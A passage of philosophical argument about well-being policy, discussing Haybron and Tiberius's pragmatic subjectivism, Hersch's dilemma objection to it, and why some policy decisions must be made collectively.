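The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a similar idea, pragmatic subjectivism, which holds that well-being policy should promote what its beneficiaries see as good for them. As Hersch describes their argument, nobody has direct access to the truth about welfare, and people's own values are the best available evidence. The major theories also agree about what matters most for most people, and most people value those things.

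Hersch replies that pragmatic subjectivism faces a dilemma. If policy keeps to the goods that all the theories agree on, pragmatic subjectivism is redundant, because any one of the theories would give the same advice. If policy goes further, people may be mistaken about what is good for them, and without a theory of welfare there is no standard for telling when they are.

The dilemma also applies to the unanimity rule, but the charge of redundancy is too strong. A government that consulted hedonism alone would approve the clinics, which the other theories also support, but it would approve the drug too. It has to consult the other theories to find out which policies they all support.

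Some decisions cannot be left to individuals. If half the people in a town take the drug, the other half lose some of their friends without choosing to. A country has to decide collectively whether to keep a national park, even if its people like to spend their weekends differently.
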